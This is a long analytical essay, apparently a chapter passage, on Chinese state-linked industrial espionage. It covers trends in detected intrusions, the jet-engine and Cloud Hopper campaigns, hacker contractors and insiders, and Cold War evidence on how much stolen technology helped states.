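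FireEye then plotted the number of active compromises each month, which fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). The decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. The number dropped again just before Xi's visit, which FireEye thought might have been an attempt to avoid embarrassment.

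FireEye could count only what its investigators and products detected, mostly at its own customers. It considered this a reasonable picture of Chinese activity but acknowledged that its coverage varied by region.

The chart probably also misses some intrusions from its last months, because FireEye had only weeks to discover one that was active in May 2016, compared with two years for one active in April 2014. APT1 had kept its access for almost a year on average. If the groups active in 2016 were even half as hard to find, many of their intrusions would have been discovered only after FireEye published, so the true fall was probably smaller than 90%. This delay is less likely to explain the start of the decline, since FireEye had more than a year to find intrusions from late 2014.

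Thirteen groups continued to break into companies in the United States, Europe or Japan between September 2015 and June 2016. One had entered an American software company in 2012 and returned in 2014 to package data on navigation projects. It came back in early 2016 and looked at files from one of those projects, but took nothing. In April and May 2016 three groups entered four companies connected with semiconductor manufacturing, and FireEye again saw no theft. These intruders may have chosen not to steal data, or FireEye may have detected them before they did.

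### Why detected intrusions fell

In June 2016 many people credited the agreement with the decline in Chinese economic cyber-espionage against the US. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that security executives and government advisers thought China appeared to be keeping its pledge. The agreement may have prolonged the decline, but it came too late to have started it. The threat of sanctions also came too late, since Obama did not create the power to impose them until April 2015.

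The indictment fits the dates much better, since prosecutors announced it on 19 May 2014, just before the decline began. James Lewis, an American expert on cybersecurity policy, said in November 2015 that the charges had "an amazing effect in China", more than he and others had hoped for. However, they did little direct harm to the Chinese state. Five officers could no longer travel safely to countries that might hand them over to the United States.

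Xi also had domestic reasons to rein in the hackers. After taking power in late 2012, he began to centralise control of military hacking and punish officials who used state resources for their own purposes. Some of APT1's contemporaries may well have been selling stolen files on the side, as Su Bin had hoped to do. In February 2014 Xi put himself in charge of a new body for internet security, and at the end of 2015 he moved the army's hackers into a new branch called the Strategic Support Force. This explanation is compatible with the previous one. Goldsmith suggested in a 2016 article, cited in *Attribution by Indictment*, that American accusations helped Xi's campaign by giving him names and a reason to act against units he already wanted to control.

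Finally, the thieves may have become harder to detect. In *The Failure of the United States' Chinese-Hacking Indictment Strategy*, Goldsmith and Williams (2018) attributed the apparent slowdown mainly to better concealment and to Xi's crackdown on freelancers. FireEye had seen one group replace its tools and add features to avoid detection in late 2014, after a report exposed one of the tools. Some commercial hacking also moved from the army to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, and its contractors, whom investigators knew less well.

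Concealment is unlikely to be the whole explanation. One group kept the same tools and servers from mid-2014 to June 2016 while it broke into chemical companies, so FireEye could easily recognise it. Another seems to have changed targets. It apparently stopped attacking American organisations but continued its attacks in Taiwan, India and Japan, still using hijacked American servers.

FireEye found no sign that the groups had changed course together, as they might have if Xi had ordered them all to stop. It concluded that reform in China, public exposure and American pressure had all contributed to the decline. That seems right, though the data can't show how much each mattered. Noisy, large-scale theft by army units probably did fall, but the count exaggerated the drop because the remaining hackers were quieter.

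### The 2018 trade findings

After investigating Chinese trade practices, the Office of the US Trade Representative reported in March 2018 that intrusions into American commercial networks "in line with Chinese industrial policy goals continue". By the end of the year the Justice Department had brought further cases, including one against two Chinese intelligence officers accused of stealing from thirteen companies. Some of the thefts alleged in the 2017 and 2018 indictments took place after Xi's pledge.

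The finding is good evidence that theft had continued, but weaker evidence that China had violated the agreement. As with Mandiant's use of the five-year plan, a match with China's broad industrial plans shows little. To show a violation, investigators would need evidence that the state knowingly supported a theft and intended it to benefit a company. The trade office was also building a case for tariffs, so it had a reason to interpret the evidence unfavourably to China.

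China rejected the accusations. When the United States proposed tariffs on about $50 billion of Chinese goods in April 2018, China proposed tariffs on American goods worth about as much. In a white paper that September, the Chinese government defended its protection of intellectual property and accused Washington of bullying.

The tariffs were a far heavier penalty than any indictment, but they were poorly targeted. President Trump often justified them by the trade deficit, and they were also a response to Chinese subsidies and barriers to American firms. As Goldsmith and Williams pointed out, this blurred the connection with hacking. Chinese officials could not have known whether ending the thefts would end the tariffs. The sanctions that Obama had created to punish such thefts were more precise, but by December 2018 the United States had not used them against China for commercial theft.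 The Treasury Secretary had reportedly blocked one proposal for fear of disrupting trade talks.

### Deterrence and what the counts can prove

By 2020 the Justice Department had brought 23 more sets of charges since the 2014 indictment, against people from China, Russia, North Korea, Iran and Syria, according to *Persistent Enforcement* (2020). Brookings' *The Dubious Strategy of Indicting the Chinese Equifax Hackers* judged that Chinese state theft had not meaningfully declined. Goldsmith and Williams thought the charges might do harm, because announcing large losses and then punishing almost nobody signals to other states that the United States is defenceless.

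That goes a little too far. Nobody knows how much China would have stolen without the charges, and the fall in hacking after May 2014 is consistent with their having had some effect. But the conditions were unusually favourable. Xi wanted tighter control of his hackers anyway, he had a state visit to protect, and the threat of sanctions was new. China had less reason to fear sanctions once it became clear that Washington was reluctant to impose them.

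Counts of detected intrusions can't settle the argument, because they depend on how often thieves break in, how well they hide, how hard defenders look and whether analysts recognise the group. Exposure may discourage some thieves, but it also shows the rest which habits gave them away, so the count can fall even if the thefts continue. A rise is also ambiguous. When American officials reported more Chinese theft in 2018, Goldsmith and Williams allowed that China might be stealing more, the United States might be detecting more, or both.

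Even a long period without detected thefts cannot show that a promise not to steal has held, though a single well-documented theft can show that it has failed. Better evidence would come from counting intrusions again years later by the date they began, with the same victims and the same monitoring throughout. Someone inside the organisation responsible could provide stronger evidence still, as Vetrov did when he gave the French the KGB's records of what it had obtained. No comparable Chinese records are public.

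Fewer thefts overall would also do little to reassure the owner of an exceptionally valuable secret. A government that cuts back on theft to avoid trouble will presumably give up the least valuable targets first. FireEye described the Chinese groups of 2016 as fewer but "more focused, calculated, and still successful" at getting into companies.

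## Suppliers, contractors and recruited insiders, 2010 to 2025

After 2015 China's Ministry of State Security replaced the army as the country's main collector of foreign business secrets. The ministry had both hackers and officers who recruited informants, and it paid private companies to do much of its hacking. ITIF's *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025), a report from an American think tank, describes intrusions, insider theft and disguised technology transfer as one "espionage ecosystem". The best evidence that officers and hackers worked together comes from a campaign against jet engine makers that began years before the ministry took the lead.

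### The jet engine campaign

In December 2009 Comac, a Chinese state-owned aircraft maker, chose a version of the LEAP engine for the C919, an airliner it hoped would compete with Boeing's and Airbus's. A joint venture of GE Aviation in the United States and Safran in France developed the LEAP. Another Chinese state company was working on a comparable engine.

Within weeks, hackers working for the ministry's branch in Jiangsu province had broken into Capstone Turbine, a gas turbine maker in Los Angeles, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's indictment in *United States v. Zhang Zhang-Gui* (2018). Prosecutors charged two officers of the branch, six hackers and two employees of a French engine maker, and listed 13 victims between January 2010 and May 2015. Several of the victims made parts for the LEAP. These are allegations, but a jury later heard some of the same evidence in another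 case.

The hackers used their victims to reach other companies. On 8 January 2010 they created an email account on Capstone's server and used it to send one of themselves a test message. They later put malware on Capstone's website to infect visitors, and registered the misspelt address capstonetrubine.com for use in fake emails. In September 2014 they infected a computer at an Oregon parts supplier through a web page belonging to the French company, a customer whose website the supplier had good reason to trust.

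The Jiangsu hackers also learned from the news. In August 2013 one sent another an article about how a group called the Syrian Electronic Army had broken into an Australian company that registers web addresses. That December they broke into the same company by the same method and took over addresses belonging to a technology firm in San Diego. The registrar had evidently not fixed the weakness, which the San Diego firm had no way to fix itself.

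### Two insiders in Suzhou

The French company had an office in Suzhou, in the same province as the Jiangsu branch. In mid-November 2013 an officer of the branch met Tian Xi, a product manager at the office, at a restaurant. Later that month the officer told Tian he would "bring the horse" (a malicious program) that night. He asked Tian to take "the Frenchmen" out to dinner, where he would pretend to run into them. In December he asked three times whether Tian had planted the program. On 25 January 2014 Tian infected a company laptop from a USB drive and texted, "The horse was planted this morning."

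The other insider, Gu Gen, managed the office's computers and their security. On 17 January he told the officer that the company was warning staff about a fake email, and the officer checked with a colleague whether their own hackers had sent it. In February an infected computer contacted an address that the hackers controlled, and American investigators told the French authorities. When the French asked Gu to look into the address, he passed the question to the officer. Several hours later one of the hackers deleted the address.

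The indictment does not name the officer or the company. The officer was almost certainly Xu Yanjun. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Government Intelligence Officer Sentenced to 20 Years in Prison*, prosecutors showed at his trial that he had directed the planting of the malware and monitored the cover-up. The appeal court's opinion identifies the company as Safran. The infected laptop belonged to a French employee who often travelled to Suzhou, and Xu wanted to use it to get into the company's network in France.

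*Huge Fan of Your Work* (2019), an account of the campaign by the American security company CrowdStrike, described insiders as a fallback for the rare cases in which the hackers could not find a way in, according to *Building China's Comac C919 airplane involved a lot of hacking, report says*. But the branch was probably hacking and recruiting insiders at the same time, since the dates in the indictment show that Xu had met Tian two months before Gu reported the warning about the fake email.

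### The GE Aviation engineer

Xu mostly approached people by inviting them to give a lecture. *United States v. Xu* (2024), the Sixth Circuit opinion rejecting his appeal, describes how he and other officers brought foreign aviation experts to China between 2013 and 2018, paying for their travel and their talks. He usually called himself Qu Hui, of a provincial science association. Xu told Chinese engineers beforehand which technology he wanted. They met the guest, then assessed the value of what they had obtained and what to ask for next. Officers hacked or copied the computers that guests left in their hotel rooms during dinner.

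In March 2017 David Zheng, a GE engineer who specialised in composite fan blades, received an invitation through LinkedIn to speak at a university in Nanjing. He replied that he could not share GE's proprietary information. But he did not tell GE about the invitation, and before the trip he copied five export-controlled training files to his own computer without permission. After the talk he received $3,500.

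The FBI began investigating the trip, and in November Zheng agreed to cooperate in return for not facing charges. Agents then wrote to Xu in Zheng's name. When Xu asked for the system's specifications and design process, the agents, with GE's help, sent him a two-page document with a warning about proprietary information. Xu still asked for a list of the files on Zheng's work laptop, much as Su Bin had worked from lists of Boeing's files, and then asked him to bring the laptop to Europe.

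Belgian police arrested Xu on 1 April 2018, when he came to meet Zheng. They found blank memory cards, photographs of Zheng's family and envelopes containing $7,000. Someone remotely wiped one of the phones police had seized from Xu and a colleague. Xu was the first Chinese intelligence officer extradited to the United States for trial. A jury convicted him in November 2021, and a judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison a year later.

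The court also had to estimate how much GE would have lost if the theft had succeeded. Prosecutors wanted to use the cost of developing an engine, which GE put at $107 million. The judge instead assumed that a Chinese competitor would have taken 1% of GE's business for one year, which came to about $50 million. Both figures rest on the assumption that China could have built a competing engine with the stolen information, which is far from certain.

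President Biden released Xu in November 2024 in an exchange for three Americans held in China (Rumpf-Whitten and Heinrich, 2024, *US swaps prisoners with China, releasing 3 convicted spies*). The exchange also freed Ji Chaoqun, a Chinese student in Chicago who had compiled background reports for Xu on possible recruits and later joined the US Army. Xu had spent less than seven years in custody. An officer considering a similar trip to Europe now knows that he risks arrest, but that his government may secure his release.

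### Cloud Hopper

Many companies pay a managed service provider to run their computers. The provider's administrators need credentials and connections that reach well inside the customer's network. APT10, a Chinese group, broke into the providers and used this access to enter their customers' networks. *Operation Cloud Hopper* (2017), a report by PwC UK and BAE Systems, made the campaign public. The two companies had been helping victims since late 2016 and were almost certain that APT10 was responsible.

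After breaking into a provider's network, often by email, the intruders collected administrators' credentials and used them to log in to the systems of customers that interested them. They put malware on minor support systems, where it drew little attention, and used more important systems to gain wider access, according to SC Magazine's *APT10's Cloud Hopper campaign exposed*. They generally copied a customer's files back to the provider's network before sending them out. To the customer, this looked like an authorised administrator using a connection set up for such work.

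In December 2018 American prosecutors charged Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong, two alleged members of APT10, and said they had worked with the ministry's Tianjin bureau. Britain, Australia and New Zealand also accused the group of acting for the Chinese government, which denied it, according to CCDCOE's *Operation Cloudhopper (2017)*.

The prosecutors did not name the victims, but Reuters identified many of them in June 2019. Hackers had broken into at least eight large service providers, including Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), IBM and Fujitsu. Five of the eight were among the world's ten largest. Carrier Management (2019) reported in a companion story that more than a dozen of the providers' customers were also victims. One was Huntington Ingalls, which builds nuclear submarines for the US Navy.

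Another was Ericsson, the Swedish maker of telephone networks, which hackers attacked five times between 2014 and 2017. Stubbs, Menn and Bing (2019) describe how its security staff named each response after a type of wine. Ericsson had repelled one wave of attacks in 2015. During "Pinot Noir", which began in September 2016, its staff finally saw that the intruders were coming in through HPE. The same people had been able to return because Ericsson did not control HPE's network.

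Many customers never found out what they had lost. The most useful records were on the provider's machines, and Reuters found that providers had withheld information from hacked customers for fear of lawsuits and bad publicity. Even a cooperative provider might have kept too few records, or records that did not distinguish an intruder from the administrator whose password he was using. An investigator could then prove that someone had connected to a customer's network, but not which files they had taken.

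The providers' public replies therefore did not rule out the possibility that the hackers had taken a great deal. DXC, formed partly from HPE's services business, told Reuters that neither it nor its customers had "experienced a material impact". IBM said it had no evidence that anyone had compromised sensitive corporate data.

The same gap makes it hard to say what China gained. *Repository of Cases*, a list from the Australian think tank ASPI, suggests that the stolen intellectual property may have been worth billions of dollars, but acknowledges that there is no concrete evidence that it helped Chinese companies. ASPI still scores the case 10 out of 12 for confidence that it was economic espionage, partly because the thefts probably fitted China's industrial plans. That is as weak a sign here as it was for APT1. The choice of Ericsson is a stronger sign because it competes directly with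 Huawei, though an intelligence service would also want to know how Ericsson's telephone networks work.

### Chip designs and borrowed passwords

The Taiwanese security company CyCraft reported in August 2020 that a group it called Chimera had broken into at least seven of Taiwan's chip companies over about two years. The group was looking for chip designs, source code and the software kits that customers use to work with a chip. In some cases it seems to have started with a valid login to a company's VPN. It then altered the server that checks passwords so that one extra password worked for every account. Employees' own passwords still worked, so they had no login problems to report.

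CyCraft linked Chimera to mainland China partly because its researchers got into one of the hackers' servers and found working instructions in simplified Chinese. This is reasonable evidence of where the operators came from, but it does not show which agency or company, if any, they worked for.

The best-known victim outside Taiwan was NXP, a large Dutch chipmaker. In November 2023 the Dutch newspaper NRC reported that Chimera had been in NXP's network from late 2017 to early 2020. The intruders used employees' details from earlier data leaks at websites such as LinkedIn and guessed passwords until they got in. They returned every few weeks to look for new material, and sent it out in encrypted archives through ordinary cloud storage services.

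NXP learned of the intrusion through an investigation at the Dutch airline Transavia, which hackers had also broken into. Investigators there found connections to NXP. NXP later acknowledged a theft but said it had suffered no material damage, because its designs were too complex to copy easily. That is plausible, but a design can also help someone look for flaws, and NXP's chips are used in bank cards and passports. Nobody has shown publicly that the thieves used the designs to copy the chips or to find flaws in them.

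### Hackers for hire

Hiring outsiders gave the ministry skills it lacked, made its role easier to deny and let it end an operation easily by dropping the contractor, according to Kozy (2022) in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*. Kozy, who had worked for the FBI and CrowdStrike, links several known groups to contractors in different Chinese cities, including APT10 in Tianjin and APT41 in Chengdu. In one intrusion in Europe, contractors broke in with tools from the Russian criminal underground, explored the network and then handed their access to ministry officers.

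Some contractors had criminal backgrounds. Tan Dailin won a hacking competition as a student in 2005, trained with the army and probably took part in attacks on the US Defense Department the following year. In 2009 Chinese forums reported that the police had arrested him for attacking other hackers' websites and blackmailing the owners. Kozy speculates that the ministry then offered him work instead of prison. In 2020 American prosecutors charged Tan as a member of APT41, which they accused of both spying and stealing for profit.

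Such people were hard to control. In the jet engine case, prosecutors alleged that one of the Jiangsu branch's hackers gave some of the branch's malware to a friend, who used it to attack the San Diego company for his own purposes. This risked exposing tools that the branch wanted to keep secret, with no benefit to the branch.

In February 2024 someone anonymously posted more than 500 internal files from i-Soon, a Shanghai contractor, on the code-sharing site GitHub. The files included contracts, sales material and staff chats. Two employees told the Associated Press that the company and the police were investigating the leak, which is good evidence that the files were genuine. Most of i-Soon's customers were police bureaus, but it also sold to the Ministry of State Security and the army.

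The Chinese state was buying from small businesses that competed for contracts, and the prices were surprisingly low. According to one document, i-Soon had charged about $55,000 for data from Vietnam's economy ministry. Its staff complained about low pay. Another contractor, Chengdu 404, which American prosecutors had linked to APT41, was suing i-Soon over a software deal.

In March 2025 the US Justice Department charged eight i-Soon employees and two police officers. Prosecutors alleged that i-Soon had worked for at least 43 bureaus of China's Ministry of State Security and Ministry of Public Security, and had charged between $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into. Under this arrangement, i-Soon was paid for a successful break-in even if the inbox held nothing useful. In some cases i-Soon had also stolen data on its own initiative and then looked for a buyer.

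That last allegation matters to companies that think no government has a reason to target them. The Soviet system started with an engineer's request, and Su Bin chose files he thought he could sell. A contractor that steals first and looks for a customer later may break into any company whose data it thinks it can sell.

The i-Soon files are weaker evidence about industrial secrets because the data they describe was mostly telephone records, immigration records and government email, which served surveillance and political spying. The prices are for that kind of data, so they give little idea of what a state would pay for engine plans. The charges announced the same day against two other hackers, Yin Kecheng and Zhou Shuai, are more relevant because their alleged victims included technology companies and defence contractors.

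### Why attackers choose a weaker party

A company cannot close every connection to its suppliers, because the suppliers need them to do their work. An intruder who takes over such a connection starts with access that the victim has already approved. He may also reach many customers through one supplier, which can justify spending far more effort on the supplier than on any single customer. Russian hackers used this approach in 2020, when they hid a backdoor in an update to network software made by SolarWinds.

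The supplier also has less reason to guard the secret, since it did not pay to create it and will not lose a market if a rival obtains it. At worst, it doesn't know which of its connections leads to something valuable. Better security at the supplier helps, but a customer can also limit the damage by restricting the supplier's access to particular machines and tasks, and by keeping its own records of what the supplier's accounts do. BAE Systems (2017) similarly warned that a provider's connections could let attackers in if the two sides neglected security.

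A foreign office can also be the weaker party. Safran's staff in Suzhou lived within reach of the officers who recruited them, and according to Kozy, Chinese law obliges citizens and companies to help the intelligence services. Kozy also says the ministry has pressured people abroad through relatives in China. Tian and Gu may have been willing, but employees in their position would have found it hard to refuse. More careful background checks before hiring might not have helped.

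### The limits of insiders

Insiders are slow to recruit and hard to replace. Xu needed about ten weeks from his first known meeting with Tian to get one laptop infected, and investigators noticed its traffic within a month. Hackers can send the same email to hundreds of employees and try again the next week, but each person approached as a possible insider learns that a spy is interested in the company. That person may report the approach or start working with investigators. GE's engineer did not report it, but he later cooperated with them.

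Meeting insiders also exposes the officer who runs them. The hackers named in the 2018 indictment stayed in China, but Xu had to travel because he wanted the contents of a laptop and believed its owner could not come to China that spring. Some officers would presumably have accepted fewer files sent over the internet.

Insiders can usually take only what they have access to, unless they help hackers reach the rest. Tian's job in Suzhou did not give him access to everything in France, so Xu used him to get malware onto the laptop of someone who travelled between the two. Gu's knowledge of what the defenders were doing mattered more than his access to the engine designs, because an insider in the security team can make an intrusion last longer even if he never copies a file.

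It is also hard to tell whom an insider is working for. In a separate case, a court upheld the conviction of another former GE engineer, Xiaoqing Zheng, for conspiring to commit economic espionage with stolen turbine secrets. Zheng argued that prosecutors had never proved a foreign government sponsored or coordinated the theft. The judges replied that the law did not require such proof, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-GE Engineer's Economic Espionage Conviction Withstands Appeal* (2024). Kozy counts Xiaoqing Zheng among Xu's recruits but may have confused him with David Zheng, the engineer Xu approached through LinkedIn.

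The court found that Xu generally approached people with connections to China. This shows whom the ministry thought it could persuade, but not how many agreed, and it would be a poor reason to suspect everyone with such a background. The known cases also do not show how often recruitment works, because insiders whom nobody notices leave no trial record. The GE engineer's case became public because the FBI looked into his trip.

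## What states could build from stolen secrets

Victims can sometimes work out what a thief took, but seldom what anyone made with it. The best evidence comes from the Cold War, because some of the archives have opened and the outcomes are known. It suggests that stolen secrets could save a capable country a few years, but did little for a country that lacked the factories, materials or people to use them.

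### The atomic bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after the Americans. The CIA had thought mid-1953 was the most likely date. In 1945, many Western officers and politicians expected the Soviets to need many years, according to The New York Review of Books.

The first Soviet atomic bomb was a close copy of the plutonium weapon dropped on Nagasaki. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, was one of several Soviet sources and gave a detailed description of the American weapon in 1945. For a couple of years, most of Moscow's information about the American project had come through Britain, which was exchanging results with the United States, according to an Atomic Heritage Foundation oral history. In 2019 the historians Harvey Klehr and John Earl Haynes identified a fourth spy inside the project,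 named Seborer, but The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019) reports that they were still waiting for files on what his work had involved.

David Holloway, the leading Western historian of the Soviet bomb, believes the stolen secrets saved "months or even years", according to Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995). Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who ran the project, wrote to a senior party official that espionage let his team bypass "many very labor-intensive phases". Most estimates of the time saved are around one or two years.

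The main reason to doubt a larger figure is that a lack of plutonium, rather than of a design, held the Soviets up. Their first production reactor did not start until 1948, so a team with no stolen design would have had until then to work on one of its own. The Soviets also found more than 100 tons of uranium compounds in occupied Germany. Kurchatov estimated that this saved about a year, which may be as much as the spies saved.

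After the Cold War, KGB veterans and Soviet physicists argued publicly over who deserved credit for the Soviet atomic bomb. Yuli Khariton, the chief designer, conceded that the first bomb copied the American one, but pointed out that his team's own design, tested in 1951, was about twice as powerful at roughly half the weight. That is consistent with espionage having saved about two years, though the team presumably learned something from building the copy.

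Secrecy reduced the value of the material. Kurchatov could not tell most of his colleagues where his information came from, and his superiors feared it might be a deception, so the physicists repeated many of the measurements and calculations themselves. The material spared them the dead ends, but they still had to do much of the work.

### The Tu-4 bomber

In 1944 several American B-29 bombers made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East after raids on Japan. The Soviet Union, which was not yet at war with Japan, kept the aircraft. In June 1945 Stalin ordered the designer Andrei Tupolev to copy the B-29 exactly. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber*, Tupolev's bureau was to take one apart in the reverse order of Boeing's assembly, then give each part to a suitable factory to reproduce. The copy, the Tu-4, flew in May 1947. The Soviet Union had built about 850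 of them, based on three American aircraft, by the time production ended, according to CBS News' *Piece By Piece*.

Few attempts at copying have gone as well as this one, and the conditions were unusual. The engineers had the complete aircraft, so they could measure anything they did not understand. They could also draw on all of Soviet industry. They did not have to copy the engine, which was the hardest part, because Soviet factories already made a suitable one, descended from an American design they had built under licence since the 1930s.

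The Tu-4, the Soviet copy of the American B-29 bomber, entered service in 1949, seven years after the B-29 first flew. Two years later, Soviet-built jet fighters were shooting down B-29s over Korea. The experience Soviet factories gained with new materials and electronics probably mattered more in the long run than the aircraft itself.

### What East Germany gained from its informants

The bomb and the Tu-4 had Stalin's personal attention, so they are weak evidence about more ordinary industrial theft. The best study of that is Glitz and Meyersson's *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (2020), which uses the files of the Stasi, East Germany's security ministry. They estimate that without espionage, East German productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3% lower by the end of the Cold War. The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) puts the gain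 from spying at roughly 10 billion euros a year.

The Stasi logged each piece of scientific or technical information that its foreign informants sent in, with its date, source and some keywords. The log survived the collapse of East Germany by luck. An earlier version of the study, Glitz and Meyersson (2017), counts 189,725 items from 2,968 informants between 1968 and 1989. The median informant sent four items, while one at the East German embassy in Washington sent 5,344. The two economists assigned the most common keywords to 16 industrial sectors, which let them place 151,627 of the items. About two-thirds of those concerned computers and electronics.

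They compared this flow with total factor productivity, the part of a sector's output that its labour and capital do not explain. If *g* is the logarithm of West German productivity divided by East German productivity in a sector, their main equation is roughly:

change in *g* over the next three years = *ρ*(*S*/*Y*) + *ηP* − *θg* + sector effect + year effect + error

Here *S* is the number of items received in the previous three years, *Y* is the sector's output in millions of euros, and *P* is the gap in patent applications, which stands in for each country's own research. The equation includes *g* because sectors that are further behind tend to catch up faster anyway. In the 2017 version, *ρ* was −0.049. A sector that received 1.4 more items per million euros of output (one standard deviation) therefore closed the gap by nearly seven percentage points more over three years.

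A correlation like this could easily be misleading, because the Stasi might have sent its spies to sectors that were about to catch up anyway, or to ones that were about to fall behind. A burst of West German inventions would also have widened the gap while giving the spies more to steal. Glitz and Meyersson therefore looked for changes in the flow that were unrelated to the Stasi's plans at the time. They first used only informants already active in 1970, whose positions the Stasi had chosen years before. Then they used the departure of productive informants, many of whom had presumably retired or changed jobs. Both methods gave larger effects than the simple correlation, at −0.066 and −0.121, though the differences were not statistically significant.

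They also checked whether the Stasi's reports were correlated with productivity in 18 other Western countries, which never saw the reports, and found that overall they were not. The productivity gap between East and West Germany narrowed because East German productivity grew faster, not because West Germany's slowed. That makes sense, since companies in the two countries seldom competed for the same customers.

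It seems fairly certain that there was a gain, but less certain how large it was. The 2017 version, which used the same archive to address the same question, put the total at about 6%, less than half the published figure. Both versions also depend on converting a planned economy's accounts into euros.

The gain was very uneven. In the quarter of cases where East Germany was closest to West German productivity, the effect of each item was about twelve times as large as in the quarter where it was furthest behind, where the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. Quality mattered too. The Stasi's evaluators rated under 3% of the items they assessed "very valuable", and these seem to have produced much of the benefit. (Items rated low also appeared to help, which suggests that the ratings were rough.)

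Espionage also displaced East Germany's own research. Sectors that received more stolen information went on to file fewer patents. In the 2017 estimates, those 1.4 extra items per million euros of output were associated with a drop in patenting equal to about half the East German average. "It's not a strategy to become a world leader," Meyersson said in an article excerpted by OODA Loop.

Spying helped East Germany's electronics industry, but the industry still fell further behind West Germany's. West German productivity in the sector was 4.8 times East Germany's in 1972 and 5.2 times in 1989. Glitz and Meyersson estimate that the 1989 figure would have been 6.6 times without the spying. East German engineers had successfully copied the IBM 360 mainframe by the early 1970s. In 1986 the head of the optics company Carl Zeiss Jena asked the Stasi for documents and samples of a one-megabit memory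 chip, and informants delivered material on it in 1988. East Germany made some sample chips but never mass-produced them.

The spying still looks like a bargain for the state. The last head of the Stasi's foreign intelligence service put its yearly operating budget in the late 1980s at 17.5 million East German marks and 13.5 million West German marks. Those figures probably leave out many costs, including the time of the engineers who had to use the material.

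Other countries should not expect the same return as East Germany. The Barcelona School of Economics' *The benefits of industrial espionage* cites the planned economy, the Western trade embargo and changes in spying since then as reasons for caution, though it considers the lessons relevant to China and Russia. Ciuriak and Ptashkina (2021), in *Quantifying Trade Secret Theft*, go further and treat the East German result as an upper limit. A country far enough behind another to gain much from stealing its technology is rarely as able to absorb that technology. East Germans also shared a language and an industrial tradition with the people they stole from.

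### Why know-how resists copying

Engineers know things that they have never written down and perhaps could not, such as how a good weld looks or which test results to ignore. People mostly acquire this tacit knowledge by practice or by working beside someone who has it. In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued, partly from interviews with American designers, that even nuclear weapons depend on it. Soviet scientists had Fuchs's description, and several British scientists had worked at Los Alamos. The Soviet Union and Britain nevertheless took longer to build a bomb than the Americans had taken to invent it. They also had fewer resources, so a lack of tacit knowledge is unlikely to be the whole reason.

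In 2015, Jon Lindsay and Tai Ming Cheung, who study Chinese security policy, applied similar reasoning to hacking. A state has to acquire the data, absorb it and apply it in a product that works or sells, and it can fail at any step. Somebody has to find the useful files among thousands, translate them, and get them to an engineer who may not be allowed to know where they came from. China has at least planned for these steps, with an official strategy for foreign technology, whether acquired legally or not, that runs from introduction through digestion and assimilation to "re-innovation".

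Gilli and Gilli (2019) make the strongest claim about the limits of theft. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, they argue that weapons have become so complex that imitation no longer saves time or money. Many scholars had assumed that a country that starts behind can catch up cheaply by copying, and Gilli and Gilli agree that this was once true. Before the First World War, for example, Germany built battleships to rival Britain's *Dreadnought* within a few years. But a modern fighter has many parts that affect one another, and small errors can ruin the whole aircraft. *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019) points out that a failure rate of 0.1% is unacceptable in the engine of a single-engine fighter. Designers learn to avoid such failures largely by trial and error, and a thief cannot get that experience from stolen files.

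The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) objects that governments have export controls because the natural barriers to copying technology are not high enough, and adds that Gilli and Gilli say little about the arms trade. The objection is partly right, but export controls also stop a rival from buying finished parts, which it can use without knowing how to make them.

### Fighters, airliners and solar panels

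China's difficulty with jet engines is the best evidence for Gilli and Gilli's argument that stolen designs are not enough to copy advanced weapons. In the 1990s China bought a licence to build the Russian Su-27 fighter, which gave it drawings, parts and Russian help without stealing them. It still relied on Russian engines for many of its fighters for two decades. The J-20, its first stealth fighter, flew with Russian engines in 2011, and new J-20s switched to Chinese engines only around 2021.

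But the switch did happen, and by 2025 China had a large fleet of J-20s and was flying a second stealth fighter, the J-35, from an aircraft carrier. The gap that Gilli and Gilli described in 2019 has clearly narrowed. It is much harder to say how much of this was due to theft, because China also bought foreign aircraft, hired foreign engineers and spent heavily on its own research. In testimony published by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission as *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology*, the cybersecurity expert James Lewis argued that the progress came from a combination of better manufacturing and foreign technology, including stolen technology. That seems more plausible than crediting either alone.

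The Y-20, a Chinese transport aircraft that looks a lot like Boeing's C-17, first flew in January 2013, about three years after Su Bin's hackers began taking Boeing's files. China had already been working on the plane for years when the theft began, with help from the Ukrainian design bureau Antonov. The files probably came too late to settle the basic layout, but they could have helped with details and testing.

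The C919 airliner entered service in 2023 with LEAP engines from the same Western venture whose suppliers the Jiangsu hackers had attacked. CrowdStrike judged in 2019 that the thefts had probably taken several years off the development of China's own replacement, but China was still testing that engine in 2025, fifteen years after the first break-in. When the United States briefly suspended exports of the LEAP that year, Comac had no Chinese engine to use instead.

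Solar panels are a different case, because theft hardly explains the dominance of Chinese companies. They already made more than half of the world's panels when hackers broke into SolarWorld in 2012. They relied on production equipment bought from Western suppliers and on engineers who had trained abroad, notably in Australia. SolarWorld said that the hackers had taken its work on a more efficient type of cell, and that Chinese rivals then quickly mass-produced it. This is quite possible, and the theft could explain some of their speed, because they had the factories to use even a few details of the process at once. But Australian researchers had published the basic idea decades earlier, and Chinese companies could have developed the cell without SolarWorld's files.

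### Where the headline loss figures come from

American politicians often say that intellectual property theft costs the country hundreds of billions of dollars a year. They usually rely on a report from the IP Commission, a private bipartisan group. *Up to $600 Billion Dollars in American Intellectual Property Stolen Annually* (2017) gives a range of $225 billion to $600 billion, which covers all thieves, not just states, and includes counterfeit goods and pirated software. In the breakdown quoted in The Money Illusion's *How costly is Chinese IP theft?*, trade secrets make up $180 billion to $540 billion of the total, which is simply 1% to 3% of American GDP.

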